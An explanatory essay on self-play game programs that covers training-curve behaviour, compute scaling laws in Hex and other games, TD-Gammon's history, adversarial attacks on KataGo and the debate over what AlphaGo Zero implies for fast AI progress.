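By September 2026, one person could train a strong chess program in a weekend. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained one in 2.5 days on a rented machine with eight consumer graphics cards, at a cost of $43.20. The program played 3.25 million games, about 7% as many as AlphaZero, and ended with a rating of 3,251 when it searched 100,000 positions a move.

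That rating does not mean that Braun reproduced AlphaZero's win. The program scored 53% against Stockfish 13, which was limited to 200,000 positions a move. AlphaZero beat an older version of Stockfish, but that version searched 70 million positions a second. Braun puts the program about 400 points below the strongest setting in the published tests used to calibrate the scale. The $43.20 also excludes the cost of all experiments before the final run, including at least four earlier training campaigns that produced weaker programs.

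Braun documented the end of the curve unusually well, with 28 rating tests over 9.2 hours of further training. The first 14 averaged 2,374 and the last 14 averaged 2,377. These tests allowed only 64 searches a move, so Braun also tested three late checkpoints with 400 searches and found no lasting gain. He expects more training of the same kind to add tens of points at most. When he moved to a larger network, the program returned to the same strength but did not exceed it, though he did not continue that experiment for long.

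Several earlier attempts went wrong in ways that a training curve could hide:

- To save computing, Braun left the last part of long games out of the training data and searched those moves less. The program then became bad at winning won positions, so more games hit the length limit and ended without a result. The makeshift results assigned to these games taught it still worse habits. At the worst point, around 30% of games reached the limit.
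- The software that prepared the network for fast play reported success but changed the network's predictions.
- An automatic rule replaced the current network with a larger one because the larger one had a lower loss, meaning that it fitted the training data better. It was about 270 points weaker. It had simply had more practice on the same data.

After the last of these, Braun switched to using matches to decide such replacements. The loss takes little compute to measure and usually makes a smooth graph, but it doesn't measure playing strength.

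### Which features recurred

The open runs differ greatly in size. The table leaves out the Leela projects, whose volunteers used many kinds of computer. Braun used a different type of GPU from the other two groups, so the GPU-days are only roughly comparable.

| Run | Game | GPUs and time | GPU-days | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | Go | 2,000 for 16 days | 32,000 | 20 million |
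| KataGo | Go | up to 28 for 19 days | about 510 | 4.2 million |
| Braun's program | Chess | 8 for 2.5 days | 20 | 3.25 million |

The most dependable feature of these curves is a fast early rise followed by a slow tail, so a forecaster could have counted on a slowdown in any new run. AlphaZero's gain per step in chess fell to about a fifth of its earlier value between one doubling of training and the next. ELF OpenGo gained only about 70 points in its last half-million steps, and the curve for Braun's program was nearly flat at the end.

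The height of the plateau was much less reliable, partly because it depends on how the program is tested. Braun's program levelled off near 2,400 with 64 searches a move, but the same network was rated 3,251 with 100,000 searches.

Variation between checkpoints was severe in ELF OpenGo and much less visible in AlphaGo Zero. One possible reason is that AlphaGo Zero tested each new network before using it, whereas ELF OpenGo, like AlphaZero, did not. KataGo had a similar test and also averaged the weights of successive networks. But when Tian and colleagues trained two small networks for 12 hours, one with such a test and one without, the one without won 100–0, probably because its computers never had to wait for test results.

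The timing of particular advances depended on the training settings too. McGrath and colleagues say that standard openings would have appeared at a different time if they had changed how often they updated the network that played the training games. They also cut the learning rate tenfold at fixed points, including step 300,000. If DeepMind's 2017 chess run used a similar schedule, AlphaZero passed Stockfish around the time of a cut, and a different schedule might have changed when that happened.

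Good settings also did not always carry over from one game to another. KataGo's mixture of fast and full searches saved training time in Go, but Braun tried a version of it in chess and gave it up. Fast searches are valuable in Go because they let the program finish more of its long games with the same amount of computation. Chess games are shorter, and in Braun's test 43% of the search effort went to fast searches of positions that the program then left out of its main training data.

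All these curves come from runs that someone thought worth publishing. McGrath and colleagues studied only the settings that had produced the strongest program, and ELF OpenGo's researchers began with a prototype whose training they could not fully describe. Only Braun reports failures at length, including a program that got stuck because of its own bad data. A forecaster watching the first hours of a new run would not have known whether it would later be published.

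## Forecasting strength from computing power

Improvement slows during any single training run, so it is hard to predict a program's final strength from the early part of its training curve. A forecaster can instead train many programs of different sizes and measure how strong the best one is for each amount of computing. Since 2021, researchers have tested whether small experiments like these predict the results of larger ones. Where they do, forecasters could estimate a program's strength before training it.

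### Hex on boards of different sizes

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder just by enlarging the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero programs on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, varying the size of the network and the length of training, and saved 2,800 versions along the way. This took about 500 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards.

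Jones rated the versions by playing them against each other. He then fixed the scale by assigning a rating of zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Weaker programs have negative ratings. His best programs split their games evenly with MoHex, so they had reached the maximum rating.

For each board, Jones took the highest rating that any program had achieved with a given amount of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. As compute increases, these ratings stay at the level of random play at first, then rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute until they reach perfect play. They keep rising because larger networks overtake smaller ones that have stopped improving.

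Between the floor and the ceiling, the fitted line is

rating = 510 × log₁₀ C − 430 × n − 4,400,

where C is the training compute in FLOP and n is the width of the board. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo points. Making the board one row wider costs 430 points, and recovering them takes 10^(430/510) ≈ 7 times as much compute.

It is less certain how fast the compute needed to improve on random play grows with board size. Jones writes that it quadruples with each step in size, but his published coefficients imply that it only doubles.

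Jones also fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict the results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error fell exponentially as he added more boards to the fit. He had already trained the programs on the larger boards, so he was testing the formula on held-back data, not forecasting unknown results. He saw no sudden jumps in strength as compute or board size increased, though he warned that this might be specific to Hex.

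### A forecast from the fitted line

The formula can estimate how strong a 9 × 9 Hex program will be before anyone pays to train it. With n = 9, the formula becomes 510 × log₁₀ C − 8,270. The floor for this board is −1,860, the strength of random play.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Forecast rating | Expected score against perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | −1,860 (floor) | 0.002% |
| 10¹⁴ | −1,130 | 0.15% |
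| 10¹⁵ | −620 | 3% |
| 10¹⁶ | −110 | 35% |
| 10¹⁷ | 0 (ceiling) | 50% |

The line reaches the ceiling at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so computing power beyond that brings no further gain. Results against MoHex alone would not show most of the rise, because the score stays near zero until about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

Forecasts for much larger boards are far less precise. Going from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, takes ten steps. If each step multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 7, the larger board needs about 280 million times as much. If the factor is 6, it needs about 60 million times as much, and if the factor is 8, over a billion. An error in the factor that would hardly matter for the next board size becomes an 18-fold range after ten steps. Nobody could check the forecast in the same way, because MoHex does not play perfectly on boards that large.

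### Trading training for search

A program can also use more compute during play by searching more positions before each move. Jones varied the amount of search on the 9 × 9 board and found that training with 10 times as much compute let a program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the compute per move. At that rate, cutting the compute per move by a factor of 64 takes about 34 times as much training compute. The compute per move can't be cut further once the program evaluates only one position per move.

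Training more in order to search less is attractive for a program that will play many games, because it is trained once but searches at every move. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search during play would take much less computing than gaining it through training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

A forecast of a program's strength therefore has to specify both budgets. More search also brings diminishing gains. Braun's chess program was rated 2,456 with 100 searches a move. Raising that to 1,000 searches added 469 points, raising it to 10,000 added another 189, and raising it to 100,000 added another 137. At the two largest settings Braun ran several searches at once, which makes each a little less well informed and may explain part of the drop in gains. But AlphaGo Fan's modest gain from a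 large cluster in 2015 fits the same pattern.

### Connect Four and Pentago

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) looked for the same relationship in two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five marbles on a 6 × 6 board and rotate a quarter of the board after placing each marble, which gives them up to 288 choices a turn. A solver plays Connect Four perfectly, and a large database makes nearly perfect play possible in Pentago.

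They described playing strength with a number γ, defined so that player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). An Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ. A rating that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute therefore means that strength follows a power law:

γ ∝ C^α, where α is the Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400.

Jones's line has an exponent of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros found much lower exponents, which were nearly the same for their two games. They also tried Oware, a game in which players move and capture seeds.

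| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength against network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Strength against training compute, with the best network size | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Best network size against training compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The third row follows from the other two. If strength grows as N^0.88 with network size N and as C^0.55 with compute C, then for the best programs at each level of compute, N^0.88 must grow as C^0.55, so N grows as C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.62. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about four times as large and use the rest for more training. The best networks in the experiments followed this prediction closely in Connect Four and Pentago.

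All these ratings came from games between related programs, which can exaggerate differences in strength. Neumann and Gros checked for this in Connect Four by creating opponents from a perfect solver weakened by varying amounts. Ratings based only on games involving these opponents gave almost the same exponent for network size, so in this game, at least, the power law was not a product of self-play ratings.

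Neumann and Gros then applied their line to DeepMind's programs. If it held for Go, chess and shogi, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were too small for the compute spent on them, by up to a factor of 100. The long, flat ends of DeepMind's training curves fit this idea, since Neumann and Gros found that training should stop well before the curve levels off. But DeepMind used a different type of network and much larger games, and the lower Oware exponent implies a much smaller shortfall. A larger network is also slower, so it can search fewer positions in a timed match. When Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four program the same computing budget per move, the advantage of larger networks eventually disappeared.

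Forecasters of language models usually predict a network's loss, its error on test data. For AlphaZero, loss was a poor guide to playing strength. On Connect Four positions labelled by a solver, the networks' error in predicting the winner hardly changed with size, even as the programs became much stronger. Forecasters therefore have to run matches to measure strength.

### Common positions and failures of scaling

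Neither study explained why strength should follow a power law. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) proposed that the power law depends on how often positions occur. Under Zipf's law, known mainly from word frequencies, the second most common item in a collection appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Neumann and Gros found this pattern in the positions that occurred during AlphaZero's training. It arises largely because games branch. Every game passes through the starting position, a fraction pass through each position after one move, and far fewer pass through any one position ten moves later. Even random play produces roughly the same pattern.

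An existing theory of language models holds that networks learn tasks in order of frequency, and that larger networks learn more of them. Each additional task is rarer and improves performance less, so performance follows a power law in network size. AlphaZero behaved similarly, evaluating common positions most accurately even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by calculation.

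Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly the programs chose moves, within a range that did not make the moves worse. This changed how often positions occurred, and the scaling exponent changed with it. That is good evidence that the frequency of positions affects the exponent, but the relationship was not the simple one that the theory predicts for language models. They say there is still no full theory connecting the frequency of positions to Elo ratings.

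In Oware and checkers, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have wrongly predicted that strength would keep rising. The programs had not reached perfect play, since Oware programs trained with other settings became stronger.

Neumann and Gros trace the failure to the way these games end. Players remove pieces until few are left, so many different games finish in the same nearly empty positions. Two kings on a checkers board, for example, can be arranged in only 992 ways. These endings become some of the most common positions in training, although a search could handle most of them without much help from the network. In Oware, larger networks evaluated the endings better and the openings worse. The largest network got better at evaluating openings early in training, then lost part of that improvement.

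The researchers suggest that this happens because the correct evaluation of an opening changes as the program improves, while that of an ending stays fixed, so the network keeps what it learned about endings. This is a hypothesis, and in 2022 they had instead blamed the way they encoded the Oware board. Chess and Go do not shrink to a small set of endings in this way, which gives some reason to expect steadier scaling there, but the evidence is weak because only four games were tested.

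### Predictions tested in 2026

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, criticise earlier studies, including Jones's, for not testing their predictions. This is a little unfair to Jones, who predicted results on larger boards from results on smaller ones. But he did not fit a line to runs that used little computing power and check whether it predicted runs of the same game that used more, which is what a developer would most want to know.

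The four researchers, all at Google DeepMind, did this with two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Their program learned by trial and error but, unlike AlphaZero, did not search ahead. To get Elo ratings without an opponent, they had pairs of programs play the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. They fitted a line to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and extended it.

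| Game and compute | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 |

At 100 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit, both predictions were about 80 points too high, which is a good result for such a long extrapolation. However, the Craftax line may have been starting to flatten. Among programs whose size the researchers had chosen by formula, the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 123 points instead of the predicted 224, so a forecast for 10²⁰ FLOP could be much further off.

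In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. Between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP, the programs learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more points than fighting enemies outside, and stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another needs little extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from the extra practice it got for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no single law is likely to hold for every game.

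The slopes differ too much between games for a forecaster to safely apply one game's slope to another. Jones had noticed that a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games. He compared this to a contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. According to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a player in such a contest gains exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in independent draws.

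| Game | Elo gain per tenfold compute | Score with twice the compute | Score with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 71% | 95% |
| Random draws | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 60% | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% |

Jones called the agreement with random draws serendipity and wanted to see whether it held in other games, but it did not. Neumann and Gros could not say why the slope for Hex is so steep. They suggested that the cause could be the game itself or the design of the networks, since Jones varied both depth and width and they varied only width.

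### From a fitted line to a match against a person

Such a line might have helped someone plan AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In October 2015 the program was rated 378 points below him. Closing that gap would take about 5.5 times as much training compute with the Hex slope, or about 52 times as much with the Connect Four slope. DeepMind would have needed to measure the slope for its own program in Go. Even then, the line would have assumed an unchanged method, but the team was also changing how it trained the networks.

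Outsiders could not have fitted such a line before October 2017, because no one outside DeepMind had a description of the algorithm to run on small boards. Jones published his line more than three years after AlphaZero, using an algorithm that he already knew would work. The closest thing available earlier was the 2014 comparison of Go networks of different sizes, but those networks copied human moves, so the comparison gave no indication of what self-play would add.

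Some evidence suggests that the straight line extends to larger games. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found Elo rising with the logarithm of compute among historical chess and Go programs. Those programs used many different methods, so the trend probably reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. A forecast can be less precise when the predicted gap in strength is large. If a program is forecast to be 1,000 points ahead of the world champion, an error of 200 points matters little, because its expected score is at least 99% either way. If the two are forecast to be level, the same error could mean an expected score of 24% or 76% instead of 50%.

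The forecaster still has to know where the champion stands on the scale. Jones measured ratings relative to perfect play, and Zheng and colleagues measured them relative to a program that acts at random. Neither scale includes human players, and adding them requires games against people. Even many such games can leave doubt about whether the program is stronger. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 1,147 rated games that a program played in an online strategy game. Whether its lead over the top-rated players was statistically significant depended on a setting that controls how far each result moves a rating. With the setting that the international chess federation uses for its strongest players, the lead was between 49 and 228 points. With a setting twice as large, the program was somewhere between 33 points behind and 216 ahead.

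## Identifying what self-play made hard to foresee

Outsiders could not have fitted a scaling law to self-play in Go before October 2017, but researchers had been trying self-play since the 1950s, so forecasters had some evidence of what it could do. Four features of the method may explain why its results still surprised them. First, it did not use human games, which had been the main guide to how strong a program could get. Second, developers could measure a program's progress by having it play against itself, out of public view. Third, fast computers could play millions of games in a few days. Fourth, the same method worked in several games, but specialists in one game had little reason to follow another.

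### What TD-Gammon had shown

The best evidence available beforehand came from backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned the game by playing against itself. Backgammon has 21 different dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so a program looking one turn ahead must consider about 420 possibilities, more than in Go. Deep search was impractical, so a program had to judge positions well, which was also the main difficulty in Go.

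TD stands for "temporal difference", the change in the network's prediction from one position to the next. After each move t, the training procedure changes the network's weights w by

Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ,

where Yₜ is the predicted result at move t, α is a small constant, and ∇Yₖ is the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the prediction made at move k. The sum covers every move up to t. If the predicted result suddenly improves, the earlier predictions were probably too low, so training raises them as well, but it raises older ones less. With λ = 0.7, the prediction from three moves back gets 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the correction. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next prediction.

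Tesauro could compare self-play with imitation. His earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from expert games, with extra inputs for concepts that experts use, and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. A self-taught network that was given only the raw board position matched it after 200,000 games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's expert inputs, the self-taught program surpassed Neurogammon and approached the level of the best humans.

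| Version of TD-Gammon | Games against top players | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

TD-Gammon also changed how people played. For thirty years, nearly all experts had opened with a risky move called slotting after certain rolls. The program rated a different move higher, and after a few players tried it in tournaments, slotting almost disappeared.

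TD-Gammon gave anyone who knew about it in 2015 a clear example of self-play beating imitation, but the example had limits. Tesauro reports in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that without the expert inputs, the program reached only a "strong intermediate level". He also gave good reasons to think that backgammon was unusually suitable for self-play. The dice force a program to explore many kinds of position, whereas in Go or chess it might keep repeating one bad strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go. Also, a small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, while in chess it can turn a win into a loss.

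In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair replaced Tesauro's learning algorithm with a much cruder one. Their program made a slightly altered copy of its network, played a few games against it, and moved the network 5% of the way towards the copy if the copy won clearly. The resulting network won 40–45% of its games against a strong public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. They concluded that TD-Gammon owed its success mainly to self-play and to the nature of backgammon, where a lucky roll can reverse the outcome until late in the game. They also noted that nobody had achieved a similar breakthrough in another game.

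### Human games as a guide to the limit

If a program learns by imitating people, their strength suggests roughly where it will stop improving. Silver recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that in the early 2000s he thought a program could pass human level only by understanding the game for itself. His doctoral work supports this memory, since he built a Go program that learned by self-play.

TD-Gammon had shown that a program could correct expert opinion in backgammon, but it was still only about level with the experts, so it did not show how far a program could surpass them. In Go, people did not know how much better than the best humans a player could be. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones.

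This uncertainty helps explain the surprise at AlphaGo Zero's margin in 2017. It explains much less about 2016, because AlphaGo passed the best humans while it still relied on human games. A forecaster could have expected a program to beat Lee without foreseeing AlphaGo Zero, to which Silver himself gave only even odds.

### Progress measured from the inside

Earlier Go programs had improved in public, on internet servers and in tournaments. A program that trains against itself can improve without outside opponents, and AlphaGo gained about 1,800 Elo points in 2015 before more than a small group of people had heard of it. Self-play made this secrecy easy but did not require it. Tian and Zhu let darkforest play on a public server while they were improving it, and DeepMind could have done the same with AlphaGo.

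The danger of measuring progress this way was well known. In Pollack and Blair's first long run, altered copies beat the current network more and more often, which looked like faster progress, but after about 20,000 rounds the network began to do worse against the outside program. A copy had needed to win only three games out of four, which an equally strong player would do 31% of the time if the games were independent. Raising the requirement in stages to seven out of eight, which an equal player would do 4% of the time, helped stop the decline.

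The ratings DeepMind calculated from games between versions of AlphaGo overstated the program's strength. Most outsiders made the opposite mistake and thought AlphaGo was too weak to beat Lee. DeepMind's internal measurement therefore explains their surprise only to the extent that it kept them from seeing the evidence.

### Millions of games in a few days

AlphaGo Zero played about 68,000 games an hour during its three-day run. It took about three hours to play as many games as the TD-Gammon network that had equalled Neurogammon, and less than two and a half to play as many as were in the collection of human games DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Fan. A graph with one point per year would show the whole climb from random moves to superhuman play as a single step.

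Forecasters could have known to measure progress in training games or computing power instead of years. In 1995, Tesauro wrote that TD-Gammon used massive computing power for training instead of for deep search during play, and found that larger networks and more training games made it substantially stronger. But forecasters would still have needed data from Go to plot strength against either measure, and would have had to guess when somebody would pay for a large training run.

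Whether the final training run took three days or three months also matters little for a forecast in years, because nineteen months passed between Hassabis's announcement that DeepMind would try pure self-play and the publication of the results. But a short run left much less time for anyone who expected to watch a program approach top-level play and prepare for its arrival.

### One method in several games

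Before AlphaZero, experience suggested that a learning method that worked in one game would do much worse in another. In 1995, Tesauro mentioned that methods like his had produced encouraging early results in chess, Go and Othello. Twenty years later, programs that used such methods were still well behind the best in chess and Go.

AlphaZero succeeded partly because it had substitutes for the dice in backgammon. Tesauro had suggested that a program for a game without dice could choose moves at random from a probability distribution, and DeepMind's programs did this during training. They also used search to correct the network's choice of moves, so the network did not have to learn every tactic. Their networks were also vastly larger than TD-Gammon's.

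According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero searched 40,000 positions a second in shogi, while Elmo searched 35 million. That is 875 times fewer, the same ratio as against Stockfish in chess. In both games, the network's evaluation of positions made up for the difference in speed, even though chess and shogi had separate programming traditions.

Chess programmers were discussing AlphaGo's method months before AlphaZero appeared. But they had good reasons to doubt that it would work in chess, and little time to reconsider, since the first AlphaZero paper came only seven weeks after the AlphaGo Zero paper. The poor record of earlier attempts to transfer learning methods probably best explains the surprise in chess, though it does not explain the surprise at AlphaGo's defeat of Lee.

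### The opponents that beat KataGo

In 2022, researchers found an unexpected weakness in a program trained by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues trained programs that beat KataGo, the strongest open Go program, without playing Go well. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and training should already have exposed any easily found weakness.

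The method used to attack KataGo resembles AlphaZero's, but the new program, called the adversary, plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own moves. When the adversary looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas ordinary search would use the adversary's own network for both sides. The adversary can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to its weights. Since a program that starts from random play would lose every game to full-strength KataGo, training began against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones, then to versions that searched more.

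The first adversary exploited a scoring technicality by getting KataGo to pass early and then passing too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

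They then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, and it found a serious weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table gives the adversary's results against the original KataGo.

| Trials KataGo searched per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
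|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Still, ten million trials take more than an hour a move on good consumer hardware, so searching more is not a practical defence. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

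Amateurs can beat this adversary, even though by the Elo formula a 97.3% score would put it about 620 points above KataGo, which is far above any professional. No single rating scale can describe results where amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else.

People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones. Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate group that trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero. That opponent won 65% of games when the copy used 800 search trials per move. Wang and colleagues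 estimate that this setting made the copy at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

Pollack and Blair had warned in the 1990s that a program that learns by self-play might explore "some narrow region of the strategy space" and remain vulnerable to other programs or human experts. AlphaGo's delusions were another clue. But Pollack and Blair did not say what the weakness would be, and apparently nobody had exploited this one in the three years that players and professionals had been using KataGo. A forecaster in 2019 could reasonably have expected that such programs would have weaknesses, but not that an amateur-level strategy would win nearly every game.

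### Defences that helped only partly

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that ran only 32 search trials a move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 trials a move.

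Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training new adversaries against the defended program.

| Defence | Trials per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
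| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from an attack that did not use rings. KataGo gave away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position made the recapture illegal. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained with that rule and received an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

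The nine-round defence made KataGo harder to attack but did not stop the attacks. The researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo almost always beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 trials. At 4,096 trials it won only 4%, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended KataGo.

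The third defence tested an explanation from KataGo's developer, who had suggested that the program's convolutional network learned a local rule for deciding whether a group was safe, and that this rule failed on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, but it was also vulnerable. They now consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself faces opponents with the same mistakes and may never have to correct them. This is plausible but unproven, since they did not train a comparable program without self-play, and a much deeper transformer might do better.

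In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against known ones, so training against many more attacks might eventually work. For now, the programs have not learned how to avoid the ring attack, which a person can explain to a novice in a few words.

Later research has looked for more robust networks and for ways to find weaknesses with less computation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested the ring attack on networks that mix convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that such a hybrid was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method of searching for situations a program handles badly, which does not require training an adversary first.

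*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports a similar fragility in self-taught programs for small poker games and other tasks when an attacker could forbid some of their actions. In one family of poker games, forbidding well-chosen actions did 2.2 times as much harm as forbidding random ones in a version with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a version with 5,531. More training did not help the programs recover. These results are only loosely comparable with the attacks on KataGo, because a Go opponent cannot forbid legal moves.

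### What the results imply for AI in general

AlphaGo Zero also revived an older dispute about AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated "foom", the idea that one AI system might quickly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could produce such a leap. Hanson thought accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies mattered more and would keep any one system from getting far ahead.

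Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in its *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that the new program supported his side of the debate. His best argument was that a simpler program had become stronger without the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. He also pointed out that one laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else, and that in about two years Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being far better than any human, although no program had improved its own design.

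Later evidence weakens parts of this. Most of the rating gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero came while DeepMind was still using human games. DeepMind's lead in Go did not last, because other groups soon built superhuman programs, and KataGo needed far less computation. The ring attack suggests that the discarded human knowledge contained something useful, because amateurs see a danger that the programs miss. Yudkowsky also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He wrote that reality had been more extreme than his own position. That counts against Hanson more than Yudkowsky, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's theory could have forecast the result.

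Hanson replied that computers have long had simple, general tools that far outdo people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, so a new one is little evidence about whether a single system could outperform the whole economy across all its tasks. Go suits such a tool because it has exact rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator. Tesauro made a similar point in 1995 when he wrote that a program can play unlimited games of backgammon but may have only a fixed amount of historical data for learning to trade shares.

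This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about the economy from Go alone. The best answer is that other systems provided similar evidence. AlphaGo Zero had fewer hand-built parts than its predecessors, and similar networks already dominated image recognition and had learned to play Atari games. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, said much the same of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple design and a great deal of computing beat many specialised programs. This bears on Hanson's argument because he had said that the best evidence would be how complex strong, broad systems turned out to be. He had also estimated that, at past rates, human-level AI might take centuries. Todd's finding that almost everyone had underestimated recent progress is a reason to distrust that kind of extrapolation.

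Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a different explanation in a written discussion with Yudkowsky in 2021. He argued that Go programs could improve so much because so little effort had gone into them before. Large jumps are common in neglected fields, but as a technology becomes valuable, more people work on it and progress becomes smoother. He therefore expected the most important advances in AI to come gradually, in an industry that was already spending heavily.

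Christiano accepted that there had been a jump. He first put Go five or six years ahead of schedule, then recalculated in Elo points. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put Go 11 years ahead. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten. This was close to what Yudkowsky had said in 2016, so by then they disagreed mainly about the cause.

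The chess results support Christiano. Programmers had been improving chess programs intensively for decades, and AlphaZero led Stockfish by at most about 100 points, compared with AlphaGo Fan's lead of 1,200 over Crazy Stone. Frequent draws in chess probably explain only part of this difference, because AlphaZero led Elmo by only about 400 points in shogi, where draws are rare.

Yudkowsky answered that a crowded industry can still overlook the right idea. He cited the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the atomic bomb as inventions that did little until they suddenly worked. Christiano replied that the first aeroplanes needed years of improvement before they mattered much, and asked him for predictions they could bet on.

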